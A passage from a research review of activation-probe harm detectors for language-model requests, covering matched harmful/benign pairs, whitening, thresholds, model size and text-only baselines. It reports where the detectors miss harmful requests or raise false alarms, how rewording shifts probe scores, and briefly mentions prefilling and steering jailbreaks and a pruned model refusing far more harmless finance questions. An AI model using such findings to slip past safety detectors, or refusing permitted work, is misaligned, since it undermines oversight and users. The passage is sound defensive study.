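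### Moving the threshold

To see how much of the problem a better threshold could solve, Schwarz chose new ones using the matched pairs themselves. The pairs were divided into five groups, with both members of a pair always in the same group. For each group in turn, the threshold was the one that minimised the balanced error on the other four groups:

balanced error = ½ · [(1 − TPR) + FPR]

Balanced error is the average of the false positive and false negative rates. It equals (1 − J)/2, where J is Youden's index. A detector that flags everything has a balanced error of 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

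With the new thresholds, the balanced error on Twin-70 was between 0.229 and 0.329, or 32 to 46 wrong decisions on 140 requests. This is an improvement for the detectors that had been flagging nearly everything, but the error is still far too high for a system that has to answer or refuse based on the score alone.

Tuning the threshold more carefully is unlikely to help much. If the scores of both classes followed bell curves of equal width, the AUROCs of 0.701 and 0.860 would imply balanced errors of 0.35 and 0.22 at the best possible threshold. The measured errors are in about the same range, so the overlap between the scores roughly accounts for them.

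### The criteria for a "wall"

Schwarz uses the term "Entanglement Wall" for a detector that separates broad data well but fails on matched pairs. The criteria, which Schwarz fixed in advance, cover the AUROC on broad data, its fall on the matched pairs, the pair ranking and the balanced error. The detector must also have at least one clear operating problem, meaning a TPR below 0.90 or an FPR above 0.20 on the pairs, or an FPR above 0.10 on XSTest. A problem is clear if the whole 95% confidence interval is on the wrong side of the limit.

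The study also defines the opposite result, which would count against a wall. It requires all of the following:

- the AUROC falls by no more than 0.10
- the pair ranking is at least 0.80
- the balanced error is at most 0.20
- the TPR on the pairs is at least 0.80
- the FPR on the pairs is at most 0.20 overall and 0.40 in the worst category
- the FPR on XSTest is at most 0.10

Here, too, the confidence intervals have to satisfy the limits. A detector that fits neither pattern counts as mixed.

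Three of the five detectors met all the criteria for a wall, and the other two were mixed. The operating problem can't explain the mixed results, because every detector's FPR on Twin-70 was far above 0.20. Pair ranking was also well above chance in every model. Most likely, the fall in AUROC or the balanced error was too small or too uncertain in those two models. With 70 pairs, the smallest fall was about 0.14, plus or minus roughly 0.06, and the smallest balanced error was 0.229, plus or minus roughly 0.07.

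The two detectors labelled "mixed" still flagged at least 69% of the harmless requests in Twin-70, more than three times the limit for the opposite pattern, so "mixed" should not be read as a partial success. In the other three sets of pairs, the AUROC also fell for every model, and the confidence intervals for the drops exclude zero.

### Better classifiers fitted on the same broad data

Schwarz tested whether the difference of means might be too crude by fitting three other classifiers on the same broad requests and hidden states: logistic regression (which also uses a single direction), a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and a small neural network. Schwarz again set the threshold at the fifth percentile of harmful scores.

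These classifiers made the opposite mistake. None of them flagged any of the 250 XSTest questions, and most flagged few of the harmless requests in Twin-70, with false-positive rates between 0 and 0.214. But they caught only between 20% and 67% of the harmful requests. Logistic regression was the best of the three at ranking:

| Model | AUROC on Twin-70 | Pairs ordered correctly | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
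| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.799 | 66 of 70 | 0.529 | 0.071 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.834 | 68 of 70 | 0.629 | 0.057 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.893 | 68 of 70 | 0.500 | 0.014 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.871 | 68 of 70 | 0.671 | 0.071 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 | 68 of 70 | 0.429 | 0.029 |

On held-out AdvBench requests, the same logistic detectors caught between 92% and 95%. Two detectors with the same training requests, hidden states and threshold rule can therefore behave almost identically on broad data, yet on the matched pairs one flags nearly everything and the other misses half of the harmful requests. Calibrating on broad data gives very little indication of where the threshold will fall among the matched scores.

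The logistic results also allow a rough estimate of how much of the score the two members of a pair share. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve with variance σ², and σ_e² is the part of that variance that a request does not share with its partner. If the harmful requests score higher by δ on average, then

AUROC = Φ(δ / (√2·σ))

pair ranking = Φ(δ / (√2·σ_e))

For Llama, the AUROC of 0.799 implies that the argument of the first Φ is 0.84, and the pair ranking of 66/70 implies that the argument of the second is 1.58. Squaring the ratio of 0.84 to 1.58 gives σ_e²/σ² = 0.28, so about 72% of the variation within each class would be shared by both partners in a pair and unrelated to which one is harmful. The exact figure is unreliable because it relies on only 70 pairs and an assumed normal distribution, but the shared part is probably large.

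Classifiers that use only words or characters are also much less accurate on the matched pairs than on the broad data, so the problem is not limited to hidden states.

### Whitening, step by step

Considering how requests vary within each class produced a much better detector. The difference of means doesn't account for this variation, so it can give a large weight to a direction along which scores vary a lot with the topic. Whitening first rescales the hidden states so that the variation within classes is the same in every direction, then compares the class averages.

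Take hidden states with two numbers. On average, harmful requests are 3 higher on the first number and no different on the second. Both numbers rise and fall with the topic, so within each class each has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4:

Σ = [5 4; 4 5]

The first step is to find the perpendicular axes along which the requests vary independently, which are the two diagonals. Along (1, 1)/√2, where both numbers rise together, the variance is 9 and the standard deviation is 3. Along (1, −1)/√2, where one number rises as the other falls, the variance and standard deviation are both 1.

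The second step is to express each hidden state in these axes and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. This turns a long, thin cloud of points into a round one with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

The third step is to take the difference of means in the new coordinates. Before the rescaling, the gap (3, 0) is 2.12 along each diagonal. The rescaling reduces it to 2.12/3 = 0.71 along the first and leaves it at 2.12 along the second. The new harm direction therefore points mostly along the second diagonal, where the topic causes less variation.

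The last step is the usual projection. The class averages are now √(0.71² + 2.12²) = 2.24 standard deviations apart, compared with 3/√5 = 1.34 for the plain difference of means. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the wider separation raises the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.94 and lowers the best balanced error from 25% to 13%.

All four steps can be combined into one formula:

s(x) = (μ_harm − μ_benign)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h(x)

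In the example, this equals (5h₁ − 4h₂)/3. The second number has a negative weight even though it is the same on average for harmful and harmless requests. It is useful because it indicates how much of the first number is due to the topic. Flagging a request when (5h₁ − 4h₂)/3 is above a threshold c is the same as flagging it when

h₁ > (3c + 4h₂)/5

This applies a threshold to the first number, and the threshold rises as the second number rises. Whitening can therefore partly replace a topic-specific threshold without needing topic labels.

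*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which studies how models represent true and false statements, also explains the formula as a projection onto the difference of means after whitening. HERALD's directions use the same formula. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) points out that there is more than one way to whiten data, because a round cloud of points stays round when rotated. The choice doesn't affect this score, since rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged.

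The method needs enough data to estimate Σ. According to *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021), the ordinary estimate gives a well-defined whitening matrix when there are far fewer dimensions than examples. Each hidden state in these models has more than 3,500 numbers, but Schwarz had only 3,008 requests for fitting. The method therefore first reduces each hidden state to at most 150 numbers, its coordinates along the axes of greatest variation.

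### How well the whitened detector works

Schwarz used a larger reference collection of 4,082 requests from 43 categories, fitting the whitened detector on 3,008 of them and calibrating it on the other 1,074. The threshold was again the fifth percentile of harmful scores, set on the 595 harmful calibration requests, so the detector caught 95% of them. It also flagged 1 of the 479 harmless calibration requests.

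The table gives the TPR and FPR at the same threshold on the matched pairs. Schwarz tested this method on only the three smaller models.

| Set | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-43 | 0.91 / 0.14 | 0.88 / 0.14 | 0.81 / 0.09 |
| Twin-70 | 0.97 / 0.26 | 0.97 / 0.20 | 0.94 / 0.16 |
| Twin-120 | 0.87 / 0.13 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.83 / 0.06 |
| Twin-217 | 0.85 / 0.07 | 0.85 / 0.07 | 0.81 / 0.05 |

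On Twin-217, the Llama detector's false positive rate fell from nearly 100% to 7%, while it still caught 85% of the harmful requests. On Twin-70, the whitened score ordered all 70 pairs correctly in each of the three models, with an AUROC between 0.945 and 0.974.

But the threshold still doesn't transfer well to the matched requests. The FPR was 0.2% on the calibration requests and between 5% and 26% on the matched ones, at least 24 times as high. An operator who relied on the reference collection would wrongly flag users who work on sensitive topics far more often than expected.

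Schwarz also tried a local version, which estimates the scatter separately for each request from the 125 most similar reference requests in each class. It raised fewer false alarms on Twin-70, flagging 9 to 11 of the 70 harmless requests. But it caught only 56% to 70% of the harmful requests on Twin-217, so it is not clearly an improvement.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from whitening, because the whitened detector also differs from the original detectors in other ways. It was fitted on about 15 times as many requests, averages over tokens instead of taking the maximum, and processes requests in the chat template. Another detector used the same reference collection and also averaged over tokens, but measured how the harm score changes between layers. Its AUROC on Twin-70 was only 0.79 to 0.91, which suggests that the extra data doesn't explain the whole gain. A clean test would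 fit the plain and whitened differences of means on the same hidden states.

The results may also somewhat overstate how well the methods work. Schwarz chose the two covariance-based methods for this threshold test after seeing that they ranked the matched pairs well, so the choice was not independent of the test data. The threshold rule, however, was fixed before the new error rates were known.

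### Removing the harmless directions altogether

If whitening helps by giving less weight to directions in which harmless requests vary a lot, removing those directions completely might help even more. Schwarz tried a similar method, which finds the smallest subspace that holds 90% of the squared length of the harmless reference requests' hidden states, removes every hidden state's component in that subspace, and fits a logistic regression on the rest.

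The AUROC on Twin-70 fell to 0.63 in Llama, 0.61 in Mistral and 0.38 in Qwen, where the ranking was worse than random. The signal that distinguishes the matched requests must therefore lie largely within, or at least depend on, the directions along which the hidden states of harmless requests are large or vary most. Geometric overlap and score overlap need different treatment here. Removing the geometric overlap destroyed most of the useful signal, while whitening kept the same directions, gave them less weight, and reduced the overlap of the scores.

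In ProSafePrune, Chen and colleagues had more success removing shared components, but they removed a much smaller part, which they chose using pseudo-harmful prompts, and they measured whether the model refused.

### Training on the matched pairs

The strongest evidence that the hidden states contain the distinction comes from classifiers that Schwarz trained directly on matched pairs. For the same three smaller models, Schwarz trained the same three types of classifier as before (logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network) on part of Twin-70 and tested them on pairs they had not seen.

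The AUROC was between 0.980 and 0.995, and the balanced error was between 0.036 and 0.114. Logistic regression did as well as the more complex classifiers, so a single direction in each model separates these requests well. This direction differs from the one found by comparing AdvBench with Alpaca. The classifiers also worked on pairs from the other sets, with an AUROC between 0.972 and 0.982 on Twin-120 and between 0.930 and 0.973 on Twin-217.

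This shows that these models represent the difference between a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, although the broadly trained score uses that information poorly. This is probably because a classifier can separate AdvBench's harmful requests from Alpaca's benign ones by subject alone, so its training doesn't require it to learn a finer distinction.

It is less certain what the matched classifiers learned, because the pairs are synthetic. A language model asked to write a harmful request and a legitimate counterpart may use typical phrasing for each, and the classifiers may have learned that phrasing. The legitimate requests might often mention training, policy or review. GPT-5.6 Sol found that the pairs were imperfectly matched in form, which makes this explanation more likely. Transfer to Twin-120 and Twin-217 only partly rules it out, because the same person reviewed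 all four sets under the same rules and could have introduced the same regularities into each. A better test would use pairs that other people wrote for another purpose, or legitimate requests from real users.

Operators should include legitimate same-topic requests in both the training and the calibration data. How many they need is an open question. Twin-70 has only seven harmless requests per category, so a category with no false alarms could still have a true FPR of up to about 41%.

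### Authorisation that a request cannot prove

Some requests are legitimate only if the user has permission. Testing a company's network for weaknesses is ordinary work for someone the company has hired but a crime for an intruder, and both might write the same request. Schwarz's labels are based on the content of a request and reflect authorisation only when the text mentions it. Nobody verified the claims of authorisation, which could not be checked because the requests were synthetic.

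A detector that matched all of these labels could therefore still wrongly allow a request from a user who falsely claims to own the system, or block a real administrator who didn't explain the purpose of the request. More training pairs would not fix either error, because the missing fact is not in the text and so can't be in the hidden states computed from it.

Schwarz suggests that access decisions should draw on evidence the operator can verify, such as the user's role or ownership of the system in question. A high score alone should not override that evidence, and operators should keep other safeguards, such as rate limits and human review, even when the score is low. The study did not test a complete system of this kind.

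## Are harmful and benign directions more entangled in smaller models?

The evidence is mixed on whether harmful and benign directions are more entangled in smaller models. The weights behind harmful answers are easier to separate from the rest in larger models, but harm scores on broad test sets are about as good at 0.8 billion parameters as at 9 billion. Harmful and harmless requests could plausibly be harder to tell apart in a small model, because its hidden states contain fewer numbers and represent the meaning of text less accurately. Settling the question would require scoring harmful and harmless requests on the same topic in several comparable sizes of one model, which none of these studies does.

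### Why a narrow model might mix up its features

A language model must represent many properties of a text at once, such as its language, subject and tone. Suppose each property, or feature, has its own direction in the hidden state, and the model adds that direction whenever the feature is present. A hidden state of d numbers can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if the model has more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. A score that measures one feature then also picks up a little of the features whose directions overlap with it.

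How much it picks up depends on d. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an average cosine of zero and a typical (root-mean-square) cosine of 1/√d. Suppose a request contains m benign features, each with strength 1 and a random direction. Each one adds its cosine with the harm direction to the harm score. The variances of independent contributions add up, so the total has a variance of m/d and a standard deviation of

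√(m/d)

The table shows this interference for m = 100. It also gives the detection rates we would expect if harm raised the score by 1, the interference followed a bell curve, and nothing else affected the score.

| Width of the hidden state | Interference | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 896 (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 0.33 | 0.983 | 75% |
| 2,048 (Llama-3.2-1B) | 0.22 | 0.999 | 99% |
| 4,096 | 0.16 | above 0.9999 | above 99.9% |

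Width matters a great deal on these numbers, but the calculation relies on some doubtful assumptions, including that m stays at 100. A larger model may represent more features of the same request, and 457 features at width 4,096 would bring the interference back to 0.33.

Learned features also don't have random directions. Llorente-Saguer found that the harm direction was on average 88.1° from a random direction across his 12 small models. The main axis of variation among harmless requests was closer to the harm direction, at 81.7° (a cosine of 0.14). In a model of width 896, a single feature at that angle adds as much variance to the score as about 19 random ones. Training may also push some features further apart than chance would, if confusing them makes the model's predictions worse.

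The calculation also assumes that the detector uses the harm feature's own direction. A fitted direction can tilt away from the benign features that interfere most, which is how whitening helps.

Finally, interference resembles random noise only across requests with different content. Two requests about phishing share many features, so interference shifts their scores by similar amounts. This could partly explain why the two scores in a matched pair tend to rise and fall together.

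### When the model doesn't compute the distinction

A probe could also fail on a weaker model simply because the model's hidden states don't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, a hidden state might encode that a request is about phishing emails but not whether the user wants to write one or spot one. The two requests would then have the same hidden state, and every probe would give them the same score, even with whitening, a different direction or a curved boundary.

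A probe trained directly on matched pairs can help distinguish this failure from interference, because it can learn to avoid much of the interference but can't recover a distinction that the model doesn't compute. Schwarz's probes of this kind worked well in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which suggests that those models compute the distinction. Schwarz didn't test smaller models, which are more likely to lack it.

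### Weights that produce harmful answers

The clearest effect of size comes from an experiment on model weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that a model needs for writing harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks. They gave each weight W the score

I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the model's loss on a harmful answer, which is high if the model considers that answer unlikely. Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly −I(W). If W = 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. The researchers ranked the weights by this score, spared those that also mattered for Alpaca instructions, and set the rest of the top group to zero. This group contained only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights.

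As they removed more weights, they measured how harmful the model's answers were under prefilling, a jailbreak that starts the model's answer with a few compliant words. They also measured the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. If harmfulness falls long before accuracy does, the ability to give harmful answers is separable from the ability to answer general-knowledge questions.

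Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the 1.5B model showed no separation, and the 14B and 32B models showed the best. Removing the 7B model's harmful answers significantly reduced its accuracy. This comparison is more convincing than most of the evidence on size because all the models come from one family.

However, training matters at least as much. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness that Orgad and colleagues achieved while lowering the model's TriviaQA score by at most five percentage points. For the last column, they also disabled the model's ability to refuse, so that it couldn't score well just by refusing more.

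| Model | Reduction under prefilling | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 37% | not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after preference training | 98% | 83% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 94% | 91% |

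The OLMo rows are successive training stages of one model, whose width never changes, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain why the base version separates so poorly. From 7B upwards, results also don't improve steadily with size. Qwen 14B and 32B lead in the last column, but with a permitted TriviaQA loss of ten points, Llama 8B reaches 97%, level with Qwen 14B and ahead of Qwen 32B at 92%. The evidence for an effect of size therefore comes mainly from the two smallest Qwen models.

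Part of the 1.5B result could also arise because a model that small may have less redundancy, so removing any of its weights does more damage. As a control, Orgad and colleagues removed the same number of random weights, of similar magnitude, from the Llama 8B, Qwen 14B and Qwen 32B models. This had almost no effect, as they expected, because hardly any single weight matters in models of that size.

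### From harmful answers to harmful requests

The pruning experiment tested how models write harmful answers, but a detector has to recognise harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues found that these abilities depend on largely different weights. After pruning, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, at least once the researchers had stopped the models from refusing to discuss them. So even though harmful writing is better separated in large models, this doesn't imply that their harm scores separate harmful requests from benign ones any better.

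The researchers also tried to remove the weights that a model uses to answer whether a request is harmful, which tests the question more directly. In Qwen2.5 14B, they could remove these weights with little damage to most other abilities. They couldn't do so in Llama 3.1 8B, where recognition of harm, TriviaQA accuracy and coherence all declined together. The larger model is less entangled here, as the hypothesis predicts, but the two models come from different families.

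The researchers also asked the pruned models harmless questions about finance, a topic on which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those for insider-trading strategies. Llama 8B's refusal rate rose from 2% before pruning to 70% after. The two Qwen models still answered about nine in ten questions at length, though they often apologised first. Apologies appeared in 73% of the 14B model's answers and 46% of the 32B model's, compared with none before pruning. These refusals and apologies resemble a harm detector's false alarms, and the effect was weaker in the larger models. But the comparison covers only three models, and Llama differs from the other two in more than size.

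### Harm scores on broad test sets

The main evidence against the hypothesis is Llorente-Saguer's extension of his experiment to larger Qwen3.5 models. At 0.8B, 2B, 4B and 9B parameters, the harm direction had an AUROC between 0.98 and 0.99 in the base, instruction-tuned and abliterated versions. The 0.8B model should have done clearly worse if small models mixed up harmful and harmless requests much more than large ones.

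The choice of layer partly determines how flat the trend looks. The series uses the layer that suits the base model for all versions of a given size. In the instruction-tuned 0.8B model, the difference of means has an AUROC of 0.987 at that layer, but only 0.964 at the layer chosen for the instruction-tuned model. This difference of 0.023 is larger than the whole range across sizes.

AUROCs between 0.98 and 0.99 can also correspond to meaningfully different TPRs. If the scores for both classes follow normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.98 gives a TPR of 72% at a 1% FPR, while 0.99 gives 83%.

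Llorente-Saguer also applied directions from one version of a model to another version of the same size, and again found no steady trend with size. TPR fell most at 4B, by 9.4 percentage points, and by at most 1.8 points at the other sizes. AUROC fell least at 9B.

His 12 small models allow another check because they have similar parameter counts but different widths. The table shows the soft-AUC results averaged over the three versions in each family.

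| Family | Width | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 0.985 | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1,024 | 0.980 | 80% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1,152 | 0.977 | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 0.986 | 86% |

The widest family does best, but the second widest does worst. The random-feature calculation predicted a jump from 75% to 99% between widths 896 and 2,048, but the measured difference is six points, within the uncertainty of these estimates. Random interference from a fixed number of features is evidently not the main source of error in these models.

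In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) do report a strong effect of width, but for emotion rather than harmfulness. They chose emotion because the narrowest models had no safety-trained version. They trained linear probes to tell sentences about pleasant events from sentences about unpleasant ones, then tested the probes on emotions absent from the training data. The probes were clearly more accurate in models whose hidden states had more than about 2,000 dimensions. They conclude that a model needs a sufficiently wide hidden state to represent abstract concepts linearly.

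Llorente-Saguer's results contradict this for harm, since a single direction worked well at widths of 896 to 1,152. The emotion experiment also mixes model families, so the wider models differ in size and training too. A narrow model may have failed because it represented the sentences' meaning less accurately.

Teo and colleagues also narrowed some models artificially. One of their methods inserts a bottleneck between two layers, which compresses the hidden state to fewer numbers and then expands it again. Jailbreaks that push the hidden state along a safety direction succeeded much less often after this change. This could mean that the direction is harder to find in a narrower space. But the researchers had to fine-tune the bottleneck model, and the training data included refusals of harmful requests, which may by themselves have made the model harder to jailbreak.

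### Same-topic requests

The matched pairs are a harder test, but Schwarz states that comparing the five models doesn't isolate the effect of scale. The models come from three families, and two of the smaller ones are abliterated.

Two comparisons between models from the same developer weakly support the hypothesis that harmful and benign directions are more entangled in smaller models. Harmful and harmless scores overlap less in Mistral Small 24B than in Mistral 7B, and less in Qwen 2.5 32B than in Qwen 2.5 7B. However, the AUROC with logistic regression rose with size in Mistral but fell slightly in Qwen.

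Model family seems to affect the overlap between harmful and benign directions more than size does. The overlap differs more among the three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters than between sizes within either family. False alarms don't fall steadily with size either, since the original detector flagged far more harmless requests in Mistral Small 24B than in Qwen 7B.

### Detectors built for small models

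Some researchers have built detectors specifically for small models. Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD-SLM*, count every model with up to 8 billion parameters as small and validate their detector on three 7B models, so their results say nothing about the 1B range. The detector takes the last token's hidden state at one layer, rescales each coordinate, and passes it to a support vector machine. This classifier compares the hidden state u with stored training examples v using the similarity

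K(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²)

which is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant γ controls how fast it falls. Unlike a single harm direction, such a classifier can draw a curved boundary around a cluster of jailbreak prompts. If it flags the prompt, the system refuses before the model writes anything.

Mia and colleagues plotted the hidden states in two dimensions. Harmless prompts formed compact clusters, and jailbreak prompts formed clusters further away. Plain harmful requests sometimes overlapped with the harmless ones, depending on the layer and model. The jailbreaks may have stood out because of their unusual format, so a detector that catches them easily could still miss plainly worded harmful requests.

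They also argue that small models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks. They tried nine attacks on two sizes of each of three model families. The average success rate was lower on the larger model for Llama 2 (44% at 7B, 33% at 13B) and Qwen 1.5 (59% at 7B, 38% at 14B), but higher for Vicuna (55% at 7B, 64% at 13B). Even a consistent trend would only have shown a difference in refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model may still represent a request as harmful when it fails to refuse it.

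Xu's *The Geometry of Jailbreaks* studied a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. The detector had an AUROC of 0.960 but an average precision of only 0.587. Average precision is the share of flags that are correct, averaged over the thresholds at which the detector catches each additional positive case. The gap might suggest that a 1B model ranks requests well but mixes them up near the threshold.

The detector's low precision mostly reflects how few positive cases there were. The test data contained 14 harmful answers and 226 refusals. The reported accuracy of 0.883 and F1 of 0.481 imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 27 of the 226 refusals, so only 13 of its 40 flags (33%) were correct. On a balanced test set, the same error rates would make 89% of flags correct. If the scores for harmful answers and refusals followed bell curves of equal width, an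 AUROC of 0.960 and this mix of cases would give an average precision of about 0.74. The measured value is lower, so some refusals must have had very high scores, but 14 positive cases are too few to say much about why.

Xu's detector averages the hidden states of the first eight tokens of the model's reply, then compares the average's distance to stored refusals with its distance to stored harmful answers. All 240 test prompts were harmful, so the detector distinguishes compliant replies from refusals but doesn't measure whether a 1B model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

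### A test that could reveal an effect of size

Broad test sets may be too easy to show a difference between small and large models. Suppose the subject and intent of a request together raise its harm score by 2, while intent alone raises it by 0.3. In the earlier calculation, interference was 0.33 at width 896 and 0.16 at width 4,096. On a broad test, where both subject and intent differ, the AUROC is above 0.9999 at either width. On matched pairs, where only intent differs, it is 0.74 in the narrow model and 0.91 in the wide one, and a threshold with a 1% FPR catches 8% of harmful requests in the narrow model and 34% in the wide one.

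The XSTest questions don't solve this problem, even though they were designed to be hard. On average across Llorente-Saguer's 12 models, HarmBench's harmful requests were easier to separate from XSTest's alarming-sounding questions (AUROC 0.979) than from Alpaca's everyday instructions (0.961).

A better experiment would compare models from one family in several sizes, say from 0.5B to 32B, all with the same kind of post-training. It would score the same matched pairs in every model, set each model's threshold to give the same FPR on separate harmless requests about the same topics, and compare the TPRs.

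Schwarz's 450 pairs would be just about enough for a first attempt. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in TPR from 50% to 60% requires roughly 385 harmful test requests per model, ignoring the gain from testing each model on the same requests. That leaves 65 pairs for setting the threshold, which is enough for an FPR limit of 5% but not 1%.

The number of requests used to fit the probes could also affect the comparison between model sizes. Teo and colleagues derive a bound on how well a linear classifier can fit random labels, and this bound grows with √(D/N) for D dimensions and N examples. With equal N, it is 2.1 times as high at width 4,096 as at width 896. A probe on the wider model may therefore overfit more, which could hide a real advantage of larger models. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of requests would show whether this happens.

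Each model would also need two probes, one fitted on broad data and one on matched pairs. If only the broad probe improves with model size, small models probably compute the distinction between harmful and benign requests, and better training data could close much of the gap with larger models. If the matched probe also improves, the smallest models probably do not fully compute the distinction, and an operator would need to run the detector on a larger model.

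## What the probe reads, and what happens when its threshold is moved

A probe can separate AdvBench from Alpaca without representing harm if the harmful requests have distinctive vocabulary and phrasing. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that such probes mostly learn these differences in wording. They trained support vector machines on the last token's hidden state in the last layer of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the training datasets. But probes trained on Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions caught at most 31% of HarmBench's harmful requests and at most 43% of AdvBench's, and in the worst cases almost none.

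Sentence form may partly explain this. AdvBench's requests are commands, like most of Alpaca's, so a probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and commands as harmless would miss most of AdvBench. Sentence form can't be the whole explanation, because the probes flagged only 5% to 21% of the prompts in Dolly, another harmless set, which contains many questions.

### Classifiers that see only the text

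Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same datasets to find out how well harmful requests can be detected from their words alone. These classifiers count words and short word sequences, and add up how much more common each is in harmful training requests than in harmless ones. Their accuracy on held-out requests from the same datasets was 84% to 100%, and mostly above 95%.

This shows that the test is easy, but not that the probe uses the same words as the word-count classifier, since two classifiers can pass an easy test for different reasons. Checking whether it does requires a test on which the word-count classifier does badly.

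Schwarz fitted two text-only controls on the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests as the activation probes. One used single words and word pairs, and the other used sequences of three to five characters. Their AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad data but between 0.535 and 0.567 on Schwarz's matched pairs, little better than guessing. The activation probes also did much worse on the matched pairs but stayed well above the text controls.

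Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, made a similar comparison using all of XSTest, which has 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones with the same alarming words. For example, the question about killing a Python process has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos trained logistic regression probes on most of the question types and tested them on the others. He then tested them on OR-Bench, which was not used in training, with 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful.

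The table shows these results alongside those of Mishra and colleagues, who rewrote harmful requests to sound harmless and harmless requests to sound harmful.

| Test | AUROC, text-only classifier | AUROC, activation probes |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarz, broad data | 0.976–0.987 | 0.996–0.999 |
| Schwarz, matched pairs | 0.535–0.567 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Tsatsos, XSTest | 0.728 | 0.878–0.931 |
| Tsatsos, OR-Bench | 0.640 | 0.669–0.840 |
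| Mishra and colleagues, ordinary held-out requests | 0.96–0.98 | at least 0.998 |
| Mishra and colleagues, reworded requests | 0.75 | 0.81 |

On the two ordinary test sets, the text-only classifiers do nearly as well as the probes. On the other four, both do worse, but the probes still outperform the classifiers. On OR-Bench, the gap ranges from 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.20 in Qwen2.5 32B. So the probes use some information beyond individual words, but how much depends on the test set and the model.

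Word counts are also a weak baseline. Mishra and colleagues trained classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small separate model computes to represent a sentence's meaning. With 2,000 training examples per class, these classifiers had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81 on the reworded requests, about the same as the probes. Most of what the probes detect beyond word counts can therefore be obtained from the text with a small language model.

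Tsatsos also gives the clearest demonstration that an easy set of harmless prompts raises AUROC. He kept the same probes and toxic prompts but replaced OR-Bench's alarming-sounding harmless prompts with 500 everyday Alpaca instructions, and every probe's AUROC rose to between 0.944 and 0.998.

### Harmful phrasing with harmless content

If a probe detects harm, removing the harmful content from a request without changing its phrasing should lower the probe's score. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful requests with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the resulting requests as harmful, depending on the model and dataset.

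Next, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned requests to change their sentence structure. The content was as harmless as before, but the flags mostly disappeared:

| Model | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, cleaned and paraphrased | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 76% flagged | 17% flagged | 76% flagged | 10% flagged |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 4% | 79% | 2% |
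| Qwen2.5 14B | 74% | 0.2% | 64% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to the phrasing typical of harmful instructions. The first step of the experiment supports this well. The second step is weaker evidence, because the same kind of probe also classified most harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets as harmless. Perhaps it classifies anything unlike its harmful training examples that way. The natural control would be to test the probes on paraphrased harmful requests. If they missed those too, the low flag rates would be little evidence that the probes had detected harmless content.

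The cleaning may also have left traces of the original requests. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sound or look like the original word, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Some cleaned requests are therefore slightly garbled, and a model could reasonably interpret them as misspelled harmful ones.

A third difficulty is that the experiment measures accuracy at the classifier's own boundary, not AUROC. Suppose harmless Alpaca instructions score around 0, cleaned requests around 6 and harmful originals around 9, with the boundary at 4.5. The probe would flag nearly every cleaned request, even though it scores them lower than the harmful ones and a boundary at 7.5 would separate the two. The flag rate would also be high if the probe gave cleaned and harmful requests the same scores, so a high flag rate doesn't show whether the probe can separate them.

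The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe questions. Schwarz's detectors, which used middle layers, the maximum over tokens and a different threshold, flagged at most 3 of the same 250 questions. Activation probes evidently don't have to raise many false alarms on safe questions that contain alarming words.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of them, depending on the dataset, so the failure does not mean that the models are unable to recognise harm. But these were the easy datasets again, and asking about the cleaned requests would be more informative.

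### High scores from an untrained model

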